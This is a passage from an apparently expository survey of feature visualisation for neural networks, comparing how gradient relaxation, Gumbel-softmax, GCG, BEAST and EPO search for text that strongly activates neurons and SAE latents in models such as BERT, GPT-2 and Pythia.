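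Changes to text seldom add up like this. A unit might respond to "New York" but to neither word alone. Starting from "the old town", a search would have to change both "old" to "New" and "town" to "York" to activate the unit, because neither change has any effect alone. Thompson and colleagues describe a similar problem for a single word made of two tokens: replacing either token alone makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation enough to compensate. A search that tried every pair of changes to a ten-token text would have to check 45 × 49,999² texts, or about 112 billion.

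Even single changes take a long time to test one by one. Thompson and colleagues kept eight texts at a time and tried 32 variants of each at each of 300 steps, or about 77,000 texts in some 200 seconds. At that rate, a single step that tested all 499,990 neighbours of one text would take more than 20 minutes. In practice, methods use gradient estimates for token swaps to choose which changes to test.

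Sound also shows that the size of an input space matters less than its structure. *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that generates speech and music as raw audio, with tens of thousands of samples per second. A few seconds of this audio contain at least as many adjustable numbers as a small image, but a gradient shows how to adjust all of them at once.

### High activations from implausible inputs

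A search can succeed and still return something unlike any real input. In *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series*, Schlegel, Keim and Sutter (2024) trained a network to sort recordings from car engines into two classes, and it classified 95 per cent of new recordings correctly. Each recording was a list of 500 numbers. Any such list is a valid input, and the gradient is exact.

To judge the results, they used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures in standard deviations how far a point lies from a dataset's average, allowing for correlations. They applied it first to the network's activations. For one class, a search without penalties produced activations about 138 units from the average, whereas those of real recordings lay within 5. Adding a target for the activation and penalties on large values and on jumps between neighbouring points reduced the distance to 3.5.

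Real recordings lay within a few dozen units of the average, but the constructed ones were millions of units away, even with the penalties. A network can therefore produce ordinary activations for a very unusual input.

These distances are so large partly because of how the measure works. Suppose two neighbouring points in a recording each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The Mahalanobis distance from the average is then about 1 for the pair (1, 1) but about 14 for (1, −1), although the values differ only in sign. With 500 closely correlated points, slight roughness can produce a huge distance. Schlegel and colleagues doubt that the measure suits raw time series, so the distances are a poor guide to how strange the recordings would look to an engineer, but they do indicate that the penalties failed to reproduce the correlations in real recordings.

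Priors are easier to write for images than for time series because photographs of dogs and photographs of buildings have similar spectra, while engine noise, heartbeats and share prices have much less in common. A penalty on sudden jumps may suit one signal but remove the spike that matters in another.

A model trained on real inputs can provide a prior when no simple rule is available. In *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (2019), directly maximising a speech classifier's output produced unnatural speech features. Searching through a decoder, a second network that generates such features, produced more natural ones, which listeners also rated more highly. *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks* (2019) applies the same idea to a network that detects singing, with a generative model as the prior.

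Text is surprisingly well suited in this respect, because a language model can measure how unexpected a passage is. Thompson and colleagues used the average cross-entropy per token, which is low for fluent text. Passages of 12 tokens from a large text collection averaged 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so they treated constructed texts below about 6 as reasonably ordinary.

### Results that nobody can read

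Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether people could recognise inputs that a network treats as equivalent to a real image or sound. They recorded the network's activations for the real input, then adjusted noise until it produced nearly the same activations at a chosen stage. The search is like feature visualisation, except that it matches a whole set of activations instead of maximising one.

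The sound experiment used two networks that recognise spoken words. Twenty people listened to two-second clips and chose the word in the middle of each clip from a list of 793. The listeners recognised far fewer words in clips constructed from the networks' later stages, although the networks still recognised those words. The same happened with ten image networks and 16 object categories. People did little better than chance on images constructed from the last stages, and many of these images looked like noise.

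A failed search can't explain this, because Feather and colleagues accepted an input only if its activations matched the original's much more closely than those of random pairs matched each other, on three measures. The network also had to assign both inputs to the same class. They tried several ways to make the results more recognisable. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately misleading inputs, helped most, but no method eliminated the difference between networks and people.

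Some of the difficulty comes from the peculiarities of individual networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that images from the late layers of a single network are unrecognisable, but the search could produce recognisable images when it switched between several networks every few steps.

Feather and colleagues used no prior, so their results may be hard to interpret because they are implausible. But a DNA sequence can be hard to interpret even when it is plausible. If a search returns a sequence that strongly activates a unit and closely resembles natural DNA, someone looking at its letters, A, C, G and T, still can't see which part matters or what it does. They would need to compare it with sequences whose function biologists already know.

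Starting from a real input doesn't guarantee a readable result either. In *Listen to Interpret* (2022), the search started from a faint version of a noisy recording and strengthened the patterns that activated a chosen unit. Listening to the results was uninformative because the noise usually remained and the sounds weren't recognisable.

Images have an advantage here, but people can't always interpret them. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on feature visualisation, warns that many constructed images show abstract patterns that people have no word for. Sometimes one can conclude only that the image may need to contain some yellow.

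### Failures of search and failures of meaning

If validity, guidance or smoothness is missing, the search may never find a real input with a high activation. Even if it finds one, the input does not help anyone understand how the unit behaves on real data unless it is plausible and readable.

The activation ratio helps to distinguish them. It is the activation of the constructed input, after conversion into a valid one, divided by that of the best dataset example. Suppose the best real text activates a unit at 20. If the constructed text reaches 12, the ratio is 0.6 and the search has failed, because the real text activates the unit more strongly. If the constructed text reaches 30, the ratio is 1.5 and the search has succeeded, but the text may still be gibberish.

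The search failed in BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler started from one of the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, out of a large collection. One run raised the activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but they could not consistently get back to the starting activation. In the speech networks studied by Feather and colleagues, the search met its target, but people still couldn't recognise the words.

For text, finding a strong activation appears to be the larger part of the problem. Cardoso and colleagues asked three people, one of them an author of the study, to rate constructed texts for 60 SAE latents from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the dataset examples). Texts from a search that ignored fluency often mixed languages and fragments of words. Even so, higher activations were correlated with higher ratings (0.645), and most texts with an activation ratio above 1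 were easy to interpret.

The raters could see the dataset examples and an explanation of each latent. Recognising a pattern with this help is easier than discovering it from the constructed text alone.

Fixing one failure can cause the other. When Cardoso and colleagues penalised text that was not fluent, a moderate penalty did not noticeably improve the ratings, and heavier penalties made it harder to reach a high activation.

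### How the main types of input compare

The following table applies the five requirements to eight types of input. It assumes the usual way of representing each type.

| Input | Validity | Guidance | Smoothness | Plausibility | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Yes: any grid of values within range is an image | Yes: one gradient covers all pixels | Mostly: pixels can change very slightly | Yes: photographs share many regularities | Often: people recognise objects and textures |
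| Sound | Yes for waveforms; a spectrogram needs conversion | Yes: one gradient covers all samples | Mostly: samples can change very slightly | Partly: simple penalties may leave speech unnatural | Often poor: results can sound like noise |
| Time series | Mostly: physical limits may apply | Yes: every value has a slope | Mostly: values can change very slightly | Partly: different signals need different priors | Partly: it takes knowledge of the signal |
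| Text | No: only whole tokens count | Partly: gradients only estimate the effect of a swap | No: one word can change everything | Yes: a language model can measure fluency | Often, once the activation is high |
| Tables | Partly: categories and linked columns limit the choices | Mostly: numerical columns have slopes | Mixed: numbers can change slightly, categories can't | Difficult: columns follow no general pattern | Partly: each value is clear, but the combination may not be |
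| Graphs | No: a link is either present or absent | Partly: gradients only estimate the effect of a link | No: one link can join two separate parts | Varies: social networks and road maps differ | Only for small graphs |
| Molecules | No: atoms must obey rules about bonds | Partly: gradients only estimate the effect of an atom or bond | No: one atom can change how a molecule behaves | Partly: known molecules provide a model | Mostly for chemists |
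| DNA and proteins | Yes: any sequence of the permitted letters counts | Partly: gradients only estimate the effect of a letter | Varies: some letters matter far more than others | Partly: natural sequences provide a model | Poor: the letters need comparison with known sequences |

Some of these entries depend on the representation. For example, molecules meet the validity requirement in encodings where every string describes a possible molecule. Proteins meet it only in a narrow sense, because a sequence can use the right letters and still fail to fold into a stable shape. For tables, the answer depends on the columns, because temperatures and pressures are easier to search over than occupations and postcodes.

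### Does a gradient make the method universal?

Neural networks calculate with continuous numbers, even when their inputs are words or categories, so one can compute a gradient with respect to an embedding and follow it uphill. *Learned Features* says of tables and text, "Technically, there is nothing to stop you". For a network that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan, the result would be some combination of previous loans, mobile phone contracts, address and other details.

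This is true of the calculation, but a gradient supplies only guidance, which is one of the five requirements. The gradient is accurate only over short distances, and the nearest valid input may be far away. The search may also produce a vector that corresponds to no input. Because a constructed embedding is a long list of numbers rather than an image a person can look at, it needs explaining as much as the unit did.

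Bäuerle and Wexler's work also contains some evidence for the objection. They gave BERT a sentence, recorded all the activations in one layer, and then, starting from a random sentence, searched for text that would reproduce them. This worked fairly well, particularly for early layers, and they concluded that their approach had no major conceptual flaw. A likely reason is that a whole layer gives the search hundreds of numbers to match for each token, while a single neuron gives it only one number to maximise. The same input space can therefore be easier or harder to search depending on the target.

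The method can still work when a requirement is missing. Thompson and colleagues avoided invalid embeddings by searching among real tokens, and found texts that activated a neuron more strongly than any passage in a sample of 500 million tokens. Two years later, Cardoso and colleagues concluded that feature visualisation is feasible for language models, provided the search suits the peculiarities of text.

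## Text by relaxing the choice of words

A gradient can't turn one word into another in small steps, but it can adjust a blend of words. Researchers therefore first tried to construct text for a unit by searching over blends and converting the result into real words at the end. This worked on one small model but largely failed on BERT, and researchers have since turned to methods that swap whole tokens. All four methods that Cardoso and colleagues compared in 2026 searched over tokens.

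The early attempts came in four versions, each meant to fix a fault in the previous one. All four start from an embedding table M, with one row per token in the vocabulary, and a grid X, with one row per position in the text and one column per token in the vocabulary. In real text, every row of X is a one-hot vector, and the network receives the embeddings E = XM.

### Optimising embeddings

The simplest version ignores X and treats the embeddings like pixels:

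E* = argmax f(E).

When the search ends, each optimised vector has to become a word, so one replaces it with the token whose embedding is nearest. This rounding can destroy the result. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a unit computes

f(e) = max(0, e₁ + e₂ − 1.2).

Among vectors of length 1, f is highest at about (0.71, 0.71), where it is about 0.21. Each token also has length 1, but its entries add up to only 1, which is below the threshold, so f is 0 for both tokens. The optimised vector is equally close to both, and rounding it to either one loses all the activation. A better search wouldn't help, because no single token activates this unit.

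*Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) reports that optimised embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.24, out of a possible 1, to the nearest real word. *Language Model Features*, a web page of experiments on GPT-2 and Llama models, objects that cosine similarities tend to be smaller in spaces with more dimensions, so a low value need not mean failure. The activation after rounding to real words is a more direct test, and on it Poerner and colleagues found that embedding ascent did worse than a search through real text.

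The nearest tokens can also give a false idea of what a vector does. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) optimised vectors that made GPT-2 Large perform one of five classification tasks, such as judging whether film reviews were positive. A penalty also pulled the vectors towards the embeddings of an unrelated text, which could be the instructions for a different task. They did this with 62 texts. On the film reviews, accuracy fell only from 92.4 to 91.9 per cent, although the vectors rounded almost word for word to the unrelated texts. Khashabi and colleagues set out to find such vectors, so an ordinary search may not end at one, but their result means that the rounded text can't be assumed to describe the vector until it has been tested.

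One remedy is to keep the search close to real tokens throughout. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) did this for GPT models in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* and reported that they could reliably find prompts that led to a chosen next word. However, they targeted the model's output rather than a unit inside it.

They also sorted the tokens into clusters and found that the token nearest to each cluster's centre was rarely a member of that cluster. The same few tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", kept turning up, and these lie near the centre of the whole vocabulary. A vector that averages many tokens can therefore round to a token unrelated to any of them.

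### Optimising the weights of a mixture

The second version adjusts X instead of E and no longer requires its rows to be one-hot:

X* = argmax f(XM).

Each row now gives every token a weight, and the token with the largest weight becomes the word at that position. This ties the search to the vocabulary, but nothing limits the weights. In the two-token example, the weights are the embedding's two numbers, so the search can keep raising both. With weights of 5 and 5, f is 8.8. Poerner and colleagues point out that the weights can also become negative, and no training text corresponds to an input such as five of one word minus three of another.

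The third version passes each row through a softmax, which makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to 1:

π_v = exp(x_v) / sum over all tokens w of exp(x_w).

In the example, every input is now (π, 1 − π). Its entries add up to 1, so f is 0 for every mixture and the false peak at (0.71, 0.71) is gone. Other false peaks remain because the softmax allows one-hot rows but does not favour them. A unit that computes e₁ × e₂, for example, gives 0 for either token but 0.25 for an even mixture, so the search ends at the mixture.

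*Language Model Features* tests this method on texts of a single token, where trying the entire vocabulary finds the best token in about two seconds on the smallest GPT-2. For four neurons in the first block, the best tokens were "Pwr", "Claud", "Peb" and "View", but gradient ascent with a softmax returned "cris", "Cola", "Cass" and "Holt". It missed the best token for all four neurons, though four is a small sample.

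### Gumbel-softmax and temperature

The fourth version forces the mixture to become a choice. It uses a formula that Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, devised for training networks that make discrete choices internally. The softmax weights π now serve as probabilities, and the network receives a different mixture, p:

p_v = exp((log π_v + g_v) / τ) / sum over all tokens w of exp((log π_w + g_w) / τ)

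g_v = −log(−log u_v), where u_v is a random number between 0 and 1.

The noise g comes from the Gumbel distribution, so picking the token with the largest log π_v + g_v is the same as drawing a token at random with probabilities π. Less likely tokens are therefore sometimes picked. The temperature, τ, controls how evenly p is spread across the tokens.

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The table shows their weights at three temperatures, first without noise and then with noise from one draw, in which u is 0.3 for the first token and 0.8 for the second.

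| Temperature | Weights without noise | Weights in this draw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.47 and 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.22 and 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.00 and 1.00 |

In this draw the noise gives the second token the largest weight, which happens in 40 per cent of draws in the long run. At a temperature of 10 the network receives an almost even blend, and at 0.1 it receives almost a single token. As the temperature drops between these values, the activation of the unit that computes e₁ × e₂ falls from 0.25 to almost 0 in this draw, so the mixture loses its advantage.

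Jang and colleagues start at a high temperature because at low temperatures the gradients vary widely from one draw to the next. A high temperature gives steadier gradients but inputs unlike any real choice, so they lower it gradually, a procedure known as annealing. In one of their experiments, the temperature after t steps was max(0.5, exp(−rt)). With r = 0.0001, it takes about 7,000 steps to reach the floor of 0.5.

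Jang and colleagues also describe a "straight-through" variant, in which the network receives the one-hot choice and only the gradient comes from the mixture. Every input is then a real token, but the gradient belongs to a slightly different input from the one the network processed.

### Success on a small model

Poerner and colleagues tested all four versions on Imaginet, a small network trained on 566,435 image captions. One half predicts the next word of a caption, and the other half predicts visual features of the scene the caption describes. They chose 160 neurons at random from the layer that produces these predictions and constructed a five-word input for each. They then compared how strongly that input activated the neuron with how strongly the best five-word sequence in a large collection of captions did.

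The first three versions did worse than this search of real text. Gumbel-softmax did better in both halves of the network, by a margin far too large to be chance. For one neuron in the visual half, the best real sequence was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.44. Gumbel-softmax constructed the sequence "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", which reached 64.46, or 1.33 times as high. The misspelling "sandwhich" comes from the model's vocabulary.

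The constructed inputs also corrected some impressions from the real ones. Captions are nearly always grammatical, so the best real sequences contain words such as "a" and "and" whether or not a neuron responds to them. The constructed sequences for the visual half rarely contained such words, which suggests that this half ignores them. Those for the half that predicts words often ended with a suitable one. For example, the input for the neuron that predicts "umbrella" ended in "under an". For the neuron that predicts "race", the best real caption was about horses, while the constructed text mentioned horses and motorcycles.

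This is good evidence that relaxation can find inputs that strongly activate neurons in a small network with a narrow vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that those inputs explain the neurons, because Poerner and colleagues assumed that a higher activation meant a better representation and used no prior to keep the text fluent.

### Failure on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler applied the same technique to BERT in 2020 and got the poor results already described. They kept the markers at the beginning and end of the sentence fixed, because the search failed completely when it could change them. Changing a single word worked more often than changing the whole sentence, but the search still sometimes missed words that would have activated the neuron strongly.

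During each run, they tracked the activation of the mixture and the activation of the rounded text, which takes the highest-weighted token at every position. Early on, the mixture could activate the neuron strongly while the rounded text did not. The gap closed as the temperature fell, but the rounded text's activation did not necessarily rise to the mixture's earlier level. Anyone who uses this method should therefore record the rounded text's activation at every step and keep the text with the highest one.

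Bäuerle and Wexler offered two explanations for the failures. One is that annealing can discard the best token too early. In one run they let the search replace a single word, and then measured the neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary at that position. The best token was "hands", but the search had given it a very low weight and never recovered it. By the end the search could choose only among the word pieces "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much.

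A small example shows how a gradient can lead to this. Suppose three tokens have weights a, b and c, and the unit computes 6ab + c². On its own, the third token scores 1 and each of the others scores 0. If all three weights start at ⅓, the slopes are 2 for a, 2 for b and ⅔ for c, so the search moves weight away from the third token. An even blend of the first two scores 1.5, which is better than any single token. When the falling temperature forces a choice between them, the score drops to 0. By then c and its slope, 2c, are both close to zero, so the gradient does not lead the search back to the third token.

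The other explanation is that a neuron may respond to a token, such as "for", regardless of the tokens around it. Lowering the temperature more slowly would not solve this.

Both explanations are plausible, but each rests on single cases. Bäuerle and Wexler did not report how often the search failed across many neurons, or how often each cause was responsible. They suspected that BERT's results differed from Imaginet's because BERT is more complex. Thompson and colleagues cited the contrast between the two models when they switched to searching over tokens, where every candidate is already real text and needs no rounding before its activation is measured.

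### Why matching a whole layer works better

Bäuerle and Wexler had more success when they used the same relaxation to reconstruct a sentence from a whole layer's activations. One likely reason is that a layer of BERT gives the search 768 numbers to match for each token, while a neuron gives it only one to maximise.

A reconstruction also has a real text as its target. In the two-token example, suppose the search tries to match the embedding (1, 0) instead of maximising f. The error is smallest, at 0, when the search reaches (1, 0), so the best continuous answer is also a valid token. When the search maximises a neuron's activation, the best answer may lie between tokens or far outside them.

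In some models, a layer's activations are enough to identify the whole text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in GPT-type models, two different texts almost never produce the same list of activations at the last token. They found no exception in billions of comparisons on six models. Their proof doesn't cover BERT, which reads text in both directions.

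Rounding optimised vectors to real tokens is difficult even here. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reconstructed ten-token texts from the last layer of GPT-2. They optimised one embedding at a time, then tested the nearest tokens in order of distance until one reproduced the activations. With 1,000 steps and up to 2,000 candidates per position, they recovered 66.9 per cent of the texts exactly. With 2,000 steps and up to 10,000 candidates, about a fifth of the vocabulary, they recovered 97.5 per cent. At some positions, the search chose the wrong token even though the optimised vector closely matched the target.

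Most of the errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. Bäuerle and Wexler had seen something similar in BERT, where "for", "and" and commas were among the first tokens to be wrong.

Part of Słowikowski and Majewski's success comes from testing real tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm does this earlier, testing a token at every step, and performs better. It recovered all of the same 100 texts and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 17.8 or 30.6 seconds for the continuous search.

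### Leaving the result in embedding space

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) questioned whether the result should be a word. They argued that if a neuron responds most strongly to something between words, forcing the result to be a word hides what the neuron encodes. Their method, feature textualization, optimises unconstrained weights over BERT's 30,522 tokens, multiplies them by the embedding table and keeps the resulting vector. They then compared this vector with the embeddings of real words.

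They applied it to 924 neurons, 77 from each of BERT's 12 layers, with an input of one token between the usual opening and closing markers. The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5. The best real token for each neuron, found by trying them all, averaged 1.28, about 3 per cent as much. The optimised vectors were only 1.29 times as long as those of the best tokens, so length alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

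The vectors did not resemble words either. Their average cosine similarity to the closest word was 0.124, whereas in the same space "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". If the 30,522 embeddings pointed in random directions, the closest one to an arbitrary vector would have a similarity of about 0.15, so 0.124 is roughly chance level. For 99.7 per cent of the neurons, the word closest to the optimised vector was not the word that activated the neuron most.

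The experiment by Baeumel and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that single neurons in BERT do not encode words and that explanations in terms of words miss most of what a neuron can do. BERT never receives the vectors used in the experiment when it reads text, so an activation of 42.5 may tell us as little about its normal behaviour as coloured static tells us about how a classifier recognises bell peppers. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may be adversarial inputs of this kind, because they used no prior. They also tested only isolated tokens, but a neuron may respond to a word only in a certain context.

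Their results were better for groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, they picked the neurons that the word activated most strongly relative to each neuron's maximum, then optimised an input vector to maximise the group's average activation. The word closest to the optimised vector was the intended one in none of the cases with 10 neurons, 48 per cent with 100, 67 per cent with 250 and 65 per cent with 450.

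Baeumel and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode a word in a cluster of 250 to 450 neurons. But a larger group of neurons also constrains the input more, as a whole layer does, so the search would become more accurate even if no such clusters existed. The method can therefore recover a word when the target constrains the input tightly enough, which a single neuron seldom does.

Relaxation is still useful for other tasks. Researchers apply it to DNA and graphs, and *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) uses it to find a label that describes a unit, rather than an input that activates it. The candidate label is a mixture of tokens. A language model classifies each token in a text by whether it fits the label, and the search adjusts the mixture until the label predicts the unit's activations as well as possible. In one example, the mixture settled on "animal"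 after several hundred steps.

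## Text by searching over tokens

A blend of tokens must eventually be converted into real text, which can remove much of the activation. Later methods avoid this by working on real text throughout. They replace one token at a time, run the model on the new text and keep replacements that raise the unit's activation. Even a ten-token text has about half a million possible single-token replacements, so these methods use the gradient only to choose which ones to test.

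### Estimating the effect of a swap

Let e_old be the embedding of the token now at some position, e_new the embedding of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at that position. The estimate is

estimated change = (e_new − e_old) · g.

The gradient-based estimate assumes that the activation keeps changing at its current rate from the old token to the new one. Suppose embeddings have two entries, a and b, and a unit computes f = 3a − 2a² + b. The current token has the embedding (0.5, 0), where f is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1).

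| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | (1.5, 0) | +1 | −1 |
| "mat" | (0.75, 0.25) | +0.5 | +0.375 |
| "sat" | (0.25, 0.5) | +0.25 | +0.125 |

The estimate ranks "cat" first, but this swap lowers f to 0, because f stops rising as a increases, well before the new embedding. The other two swaps are shorter jumps, and the estimate correctly predicts whether each raises or lowers f and which ranks higher. A search would therefore choose "cat" if it used only the estimate, but "mat" if it ran the model on all three swaps.

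These estimates take little compute because one backward pass gives g for every position, and multiplying g by the embedding table then gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. Within one position, e_old · g is the same for all replacements, so their ranking depends only on e_new · g. This is the slope that backpropagation gives for the new token's entry in a one-hot grid. Cardoso and colleagues note that Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced the estimate in 2018 in research on adversarial text.

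### The basic loop

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, turns the estimate into a search:

1. Start from a text of fixed length, often random tokens.
2. Compute the gradient and shortlist the k tokens with the highest estimates at each position.
3. Make a batch of new texts. For each one, pick a position at random and replace its token with one drawn at random from the shortlist.
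4. Run the model on every new text and measure the activation.
5. Keep the text with the highest activation and return to step 2.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and k = 512, the shortlist rules out about 99 per cent of the replacements at each position. A ten-token text still has 5,120 possible swaps, and one round may test a few dozen of them. The search runs the model on each of these candidates and keeps the best one, so a bad estimate wastes a test but puts a bad token into the text only if all the other candidates are worse.

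In Thompson and colleagues' rough experience, a shorter shortlist (a smaller k) makes the search converge faster but gives much less fluent text. They suggest starting with a small k and increasing it, so that the search improves quickly at first and later has enough variety to keep improving.

### How much the gradient helps

Cardoso and colleagues tested the estimate on 50 SAE latents from the language model Gemma 2 2B. Along searches they had already recorded, they generated 64 swaps from a gradient shortlist of 1,024 tokens and another 64 from the model's next-token predictions. They then checked how the estimate ranked the swaps that raised the activation.

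Within the shortlist, improvements were spread almost evenly over the gradient's ranking, although the largest gains clustered near the top. An accurate estimate would have put most of the improvements there. Many of the improvements that came from the model's predictions ranked poorly, and the lowest-ranked tokens were mostly punctuation and formatting. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary, the better-ranked ones raised the activation more often. The gradient is therefore useful for discarding most of the vocabulary but poor at ordering what remains, so it makes sense to sample from the shortlist and add candidates from another source.

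Chance also has a large effect. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on 50 latents, most of them difficult, three times from each of two starting texts. The median gap between the best and worst runs from the same start was 0.20 times the activation of the best dataset example. Starting from text written by a language model led to a higher activation than starting from random tokens in 62 per cent of cases. It therefore makes sense to start GCG from plausible text and run it several times.

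### Building a text from the model's predictions

A search can work without the gradient. BEAST, which Sadasivan and colleagues developed in 2024, builds a text from left to right by beam search. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, called the beam, and tries several next tokens for each, drawn from the model's predictions. It then keeps the extended texts that activate the unit most. Cardoso and colleagues kept 128 texts and tried 32 extensions of each, so building a ten-token text took up to 40,960 tests. Each test takes fairly little compute because it needs no backward pass, and the same run of the model gives both the activation and the predictions for the next token.

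BEAST cannot change earlier tokens, which is a handicap when the activation is measured at the last token, because each added token moves the measurement. Cardoso and colleagues imagine a latent that responds only to the token "foo". The beam would fill with texts ending in "foo foo foo", when a better text might have a single "foo" after the right context. In their experiments, GCG did better than BEAST in the model's early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. The two methods also tended to fail on different latents, which is a reason to combine them.

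### EPO: searching for activation and fluency together

GCG usually returns a jumble of word pieces, scripts and punctuation, because nothing in its objective favours ordinary language. Evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), which Thompson and colleagues developed from it in 2024, subtracts a penalty for text that a language model finds unexpected:

L(t) = f(t) − λ × (average cross-entropy of t per token).

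The weight λ sets how much activation the search gives up for fluency. Suppose one text has an activation of 8 and a cross-entropy of 4, and another has an activation of 10 and a cross-entropy of 8. With λ = 0.1, they score 7.6 and 9.2, so the search selects the second text, which is less fluent. Raising λ to 1 changes the scores to 4 and 2, so it selects the first.

Thompson and colleagues had no reliable way to choose λ in advance, so EPO searches with eight values at once. The values lie between 0.1 and 10, each nearly twice the one before, and EPO keeps one text for each. In every round, it uses GCG's swaps to make 32 variants of each text, then picks the best of the 256 new texts for each value of λ. The text picked for one value can be a variant of the text kept for another, and the same text can be picked for several values. Results were substantially worse when Thompson and colleagues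 required eight different texts.

The search produces a set of texts called a Pareto frontier. For any text in the set, the search has found no other that is both more fluent and more activating. A reader can compare the most fluent text with the most activating one instead of relying on one setting of the trade-off.

EPO still gets stuck in local maxima, so it restarts every 30 rounds. It draws a weight at random between 0.667 and 6, keeps the best text for that weight and discards the other seven. The frontier is worse immediately after a restart but usually much better within ten rounds. A full run of 300 rounds tests 76,800 candidates.

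The penalty's weight may need adjusting when the unit changes. Thompson and colleagues chose their settings for activations on about the same scale as cross-entropy. With a weight of 1, lowering a text's cross-entropy from 10 to 4 raises its score by 6, which is a lot for a neuron that peaks at 10 but very little for an SAE latent that peaks at 200. The model that measures fluency can differ from the model under study, as long as both use the same tokens. Thompson and colleagues found that larger models led to texts that were easier for people to understand.

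The following texts come from one run on a neuron in layer 12 of Pythia-12B:

| Activation | Cross-entropy | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 4.95 | 4.4 | HELSTON… but has not escaped entirely un |
| 6.00 | 6.5 | TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un |
| 6.78 | 9.6 | WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un |

The words "not", "escaped", "entirely" and "un" may appear in all three texts because they matter to the neuron, or only because the texts descend from the same ancestor. To check, Thompson and colleagues use the gradient to choose 32 replacement tokens at each position and measure the activation with each one. If even the best replacement causes a large drop, the unit depends on that exact token. If only some replacements do, other tokens in that position can also activate it. For this neuron, the check showed that earlier context mattered too.

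The target can also be the model's next word. Thompson and colleagues maximised the score of "dog" minus the score of its strongest rival, but had to reject every text that contained "dog" because the search otherwise tended to repeat the word. *ContextBench* describes the same shortcut in a test where EPO rewrote one sentence of a story to make a chosen word more likely. In 8 of 20 inspected stories, EPO inserted the word itself. In a story about a healthcare plan, the chosen word was "rash", meaning hasty, but EPO wrote about shingles. Such results score well and reveal something about the model, but they may not answer the researcher's question.

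### What EPO found in Pythia-12B

The best-studied case is neuron 5 in layer 10, which Thompson and colleagues call the "example" neuron. They ran EPO on it 60 times from different random texts. The strongest results contained "for example", "i.e.", "eg" or the Spanish "ejemplo". Misspellings such as "Exsample" and "exmaple" also activated the neuron, as did combinations such as "ie example, if". Thompson and colleagues take the combinations as a sign that the neuron responds to several phrases separately and adds up the evidence. Scanning ordinary text would be unlikely to suggest this, because people seldom use two of the phrases side by side.

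This interpretation holds only for strong activations. Nearly every text with an activation above 5 contained a phrase about examples, but many unrelated texts produced activations up to about 5. The highest activation varied between runs from 2.4 to 10.2, and it varied just as widely among texts with a cross-entropy below 5, from 0 to 8.6. Someone who ran EPO only once could therefore get a text unrelated to examples and mistake it for the neuron's meaning.

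Finding text that strongly activates a neuron doesn't guarantee an explanation either. For neuron 1,000 in layer 3, Thompson and colleagues found texts with higher activations than the best dataset example, which reached 4.6. These texts contained words such as "nodal" and "subsystem", list numbers such as "1:", and the word "depending". The researchers could not work out what these had in common.

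They also tested the search on 50 random directions at each of seven layers in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. To find texts whose activations pointed along each direction, they ran EPO, scanned 100 million tokens from a text collection called the Pile, and tried 1,024 texts of random tokens. To compare directions fairly, they measured each result in standard deviations above the average for the random texts.

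With no limit on fluency, EPO reached the highest values. When only EPO's texts with a cross-entropy below 6 were counted, the scan of real text did slightly better, though the results overlapped a good deal. A random direction may not correspond to anything the model uses, so the test measures the power of the search and not how well its results explain a unit. Even so, it suggests that much of EPO's advantage over real text comes from being able to produce text unlike ordinary language.

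### ContextBench and two ways to escape a local maximum

*ContextBench*, a 2026 paper from the ICLR machine-learning conference, compares such methods on a common set of tasks. One group of tasks uses 205 SAE latents from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a similar collection for a Llama model. The latents vary in how often they respond, how many different words they respond to, and whether they respond at a single token or across a whole passage.

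*ContextBench* also introduces two variants of EPO for cases where changing any single token makes the text worse, but changing several together would improve it. One of them, EPO-Assist, prompts GPT-4o every 50 rounds with the current texts, ranked by activation, to write new ones that follow the same pattern in natural language. The search then continues with the new texts added to the population.

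EPO-Inpainting rewrites parts of a text instead. Every 15 rounds, it freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, along with a random quarter or so of the rest. A second model, LLaDA, then fills in the other positions. LLaDA suits this because it can use the words on both sides of a gap, whereas most language models only predict what comes next. In a 36-token text, EPO-Inpainting keeps 9 tokens for their activations and about 7 at random, and LLaDA replaces the other 20 or so at once.

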